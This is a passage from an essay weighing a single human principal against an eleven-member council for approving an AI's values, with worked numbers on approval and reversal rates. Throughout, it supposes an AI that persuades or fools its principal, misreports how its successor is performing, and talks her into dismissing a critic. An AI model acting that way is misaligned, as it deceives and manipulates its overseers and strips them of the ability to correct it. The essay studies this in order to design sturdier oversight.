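Even an expert may not follow the AI's reasoning. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Christiano imagined an AI that justifies its design for a particle accelerator with physics nobody understands. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them. Adding more people who don't understand the argument wouldn't make the choice much easier.

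A single principal also makes it clear who is responsible. A company head who signs a document can't blame a secret ballot, so they may read it more carefully. But a persuader then knows whose habits and worries to study. Responsibility also helps less if the principal can't undo the decision.

Speed matters if a competitor is about to launch a more dangerous system or if a successor has to be changed in an emergency. But the Forethought essay predicts that some decisions will come too fast for any human to make, so its argument also counts against a single human principal. A principal who decides quickly also leaves outside critics too little time to test the draft.

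The best argument for having one person approve an AI's values may be that she can correct a mistake quickly. Suppose she approves 30% of bad drafts and withdraws each after a week, while a council approves only 8% but takes 26 weeks to withdraw each one. The average bad draft then stays in force for 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 weeks under her and 0.08 × 26 = 2.1 weeks under the council. If people can notice and reverse mistakes, the more persuadable approver does less harm.

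But the AI that persuaded her to approve the draft may also tell her how well the successor is working. If it keeps a principal it has fooled satisfied for a year in more than about 12% of cases, the council does better, even though the council is much slower. If nobody can withdraw the successor, acting quickly after approval doesn't help.

If a single principal is in charge and a persuader wins them over, there is also no dissenter with a formal right to object. With a council of eleven, a persuader who has an independent 60% chance of fooling each member will almost never fool all of them, so nearly always at least one member has voted no and can explain why. An argument that fools everyone would remove this advantage.

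Dissenters are useful only if they can do something after losing the vote, such as publish their reasons or demand an outside review before the values take effect. A single principal could give the same powers to an independent critic. But she would have to give up the power to dismiss the critic, because otherwise an AI that had won her trust might persuade her to do so.
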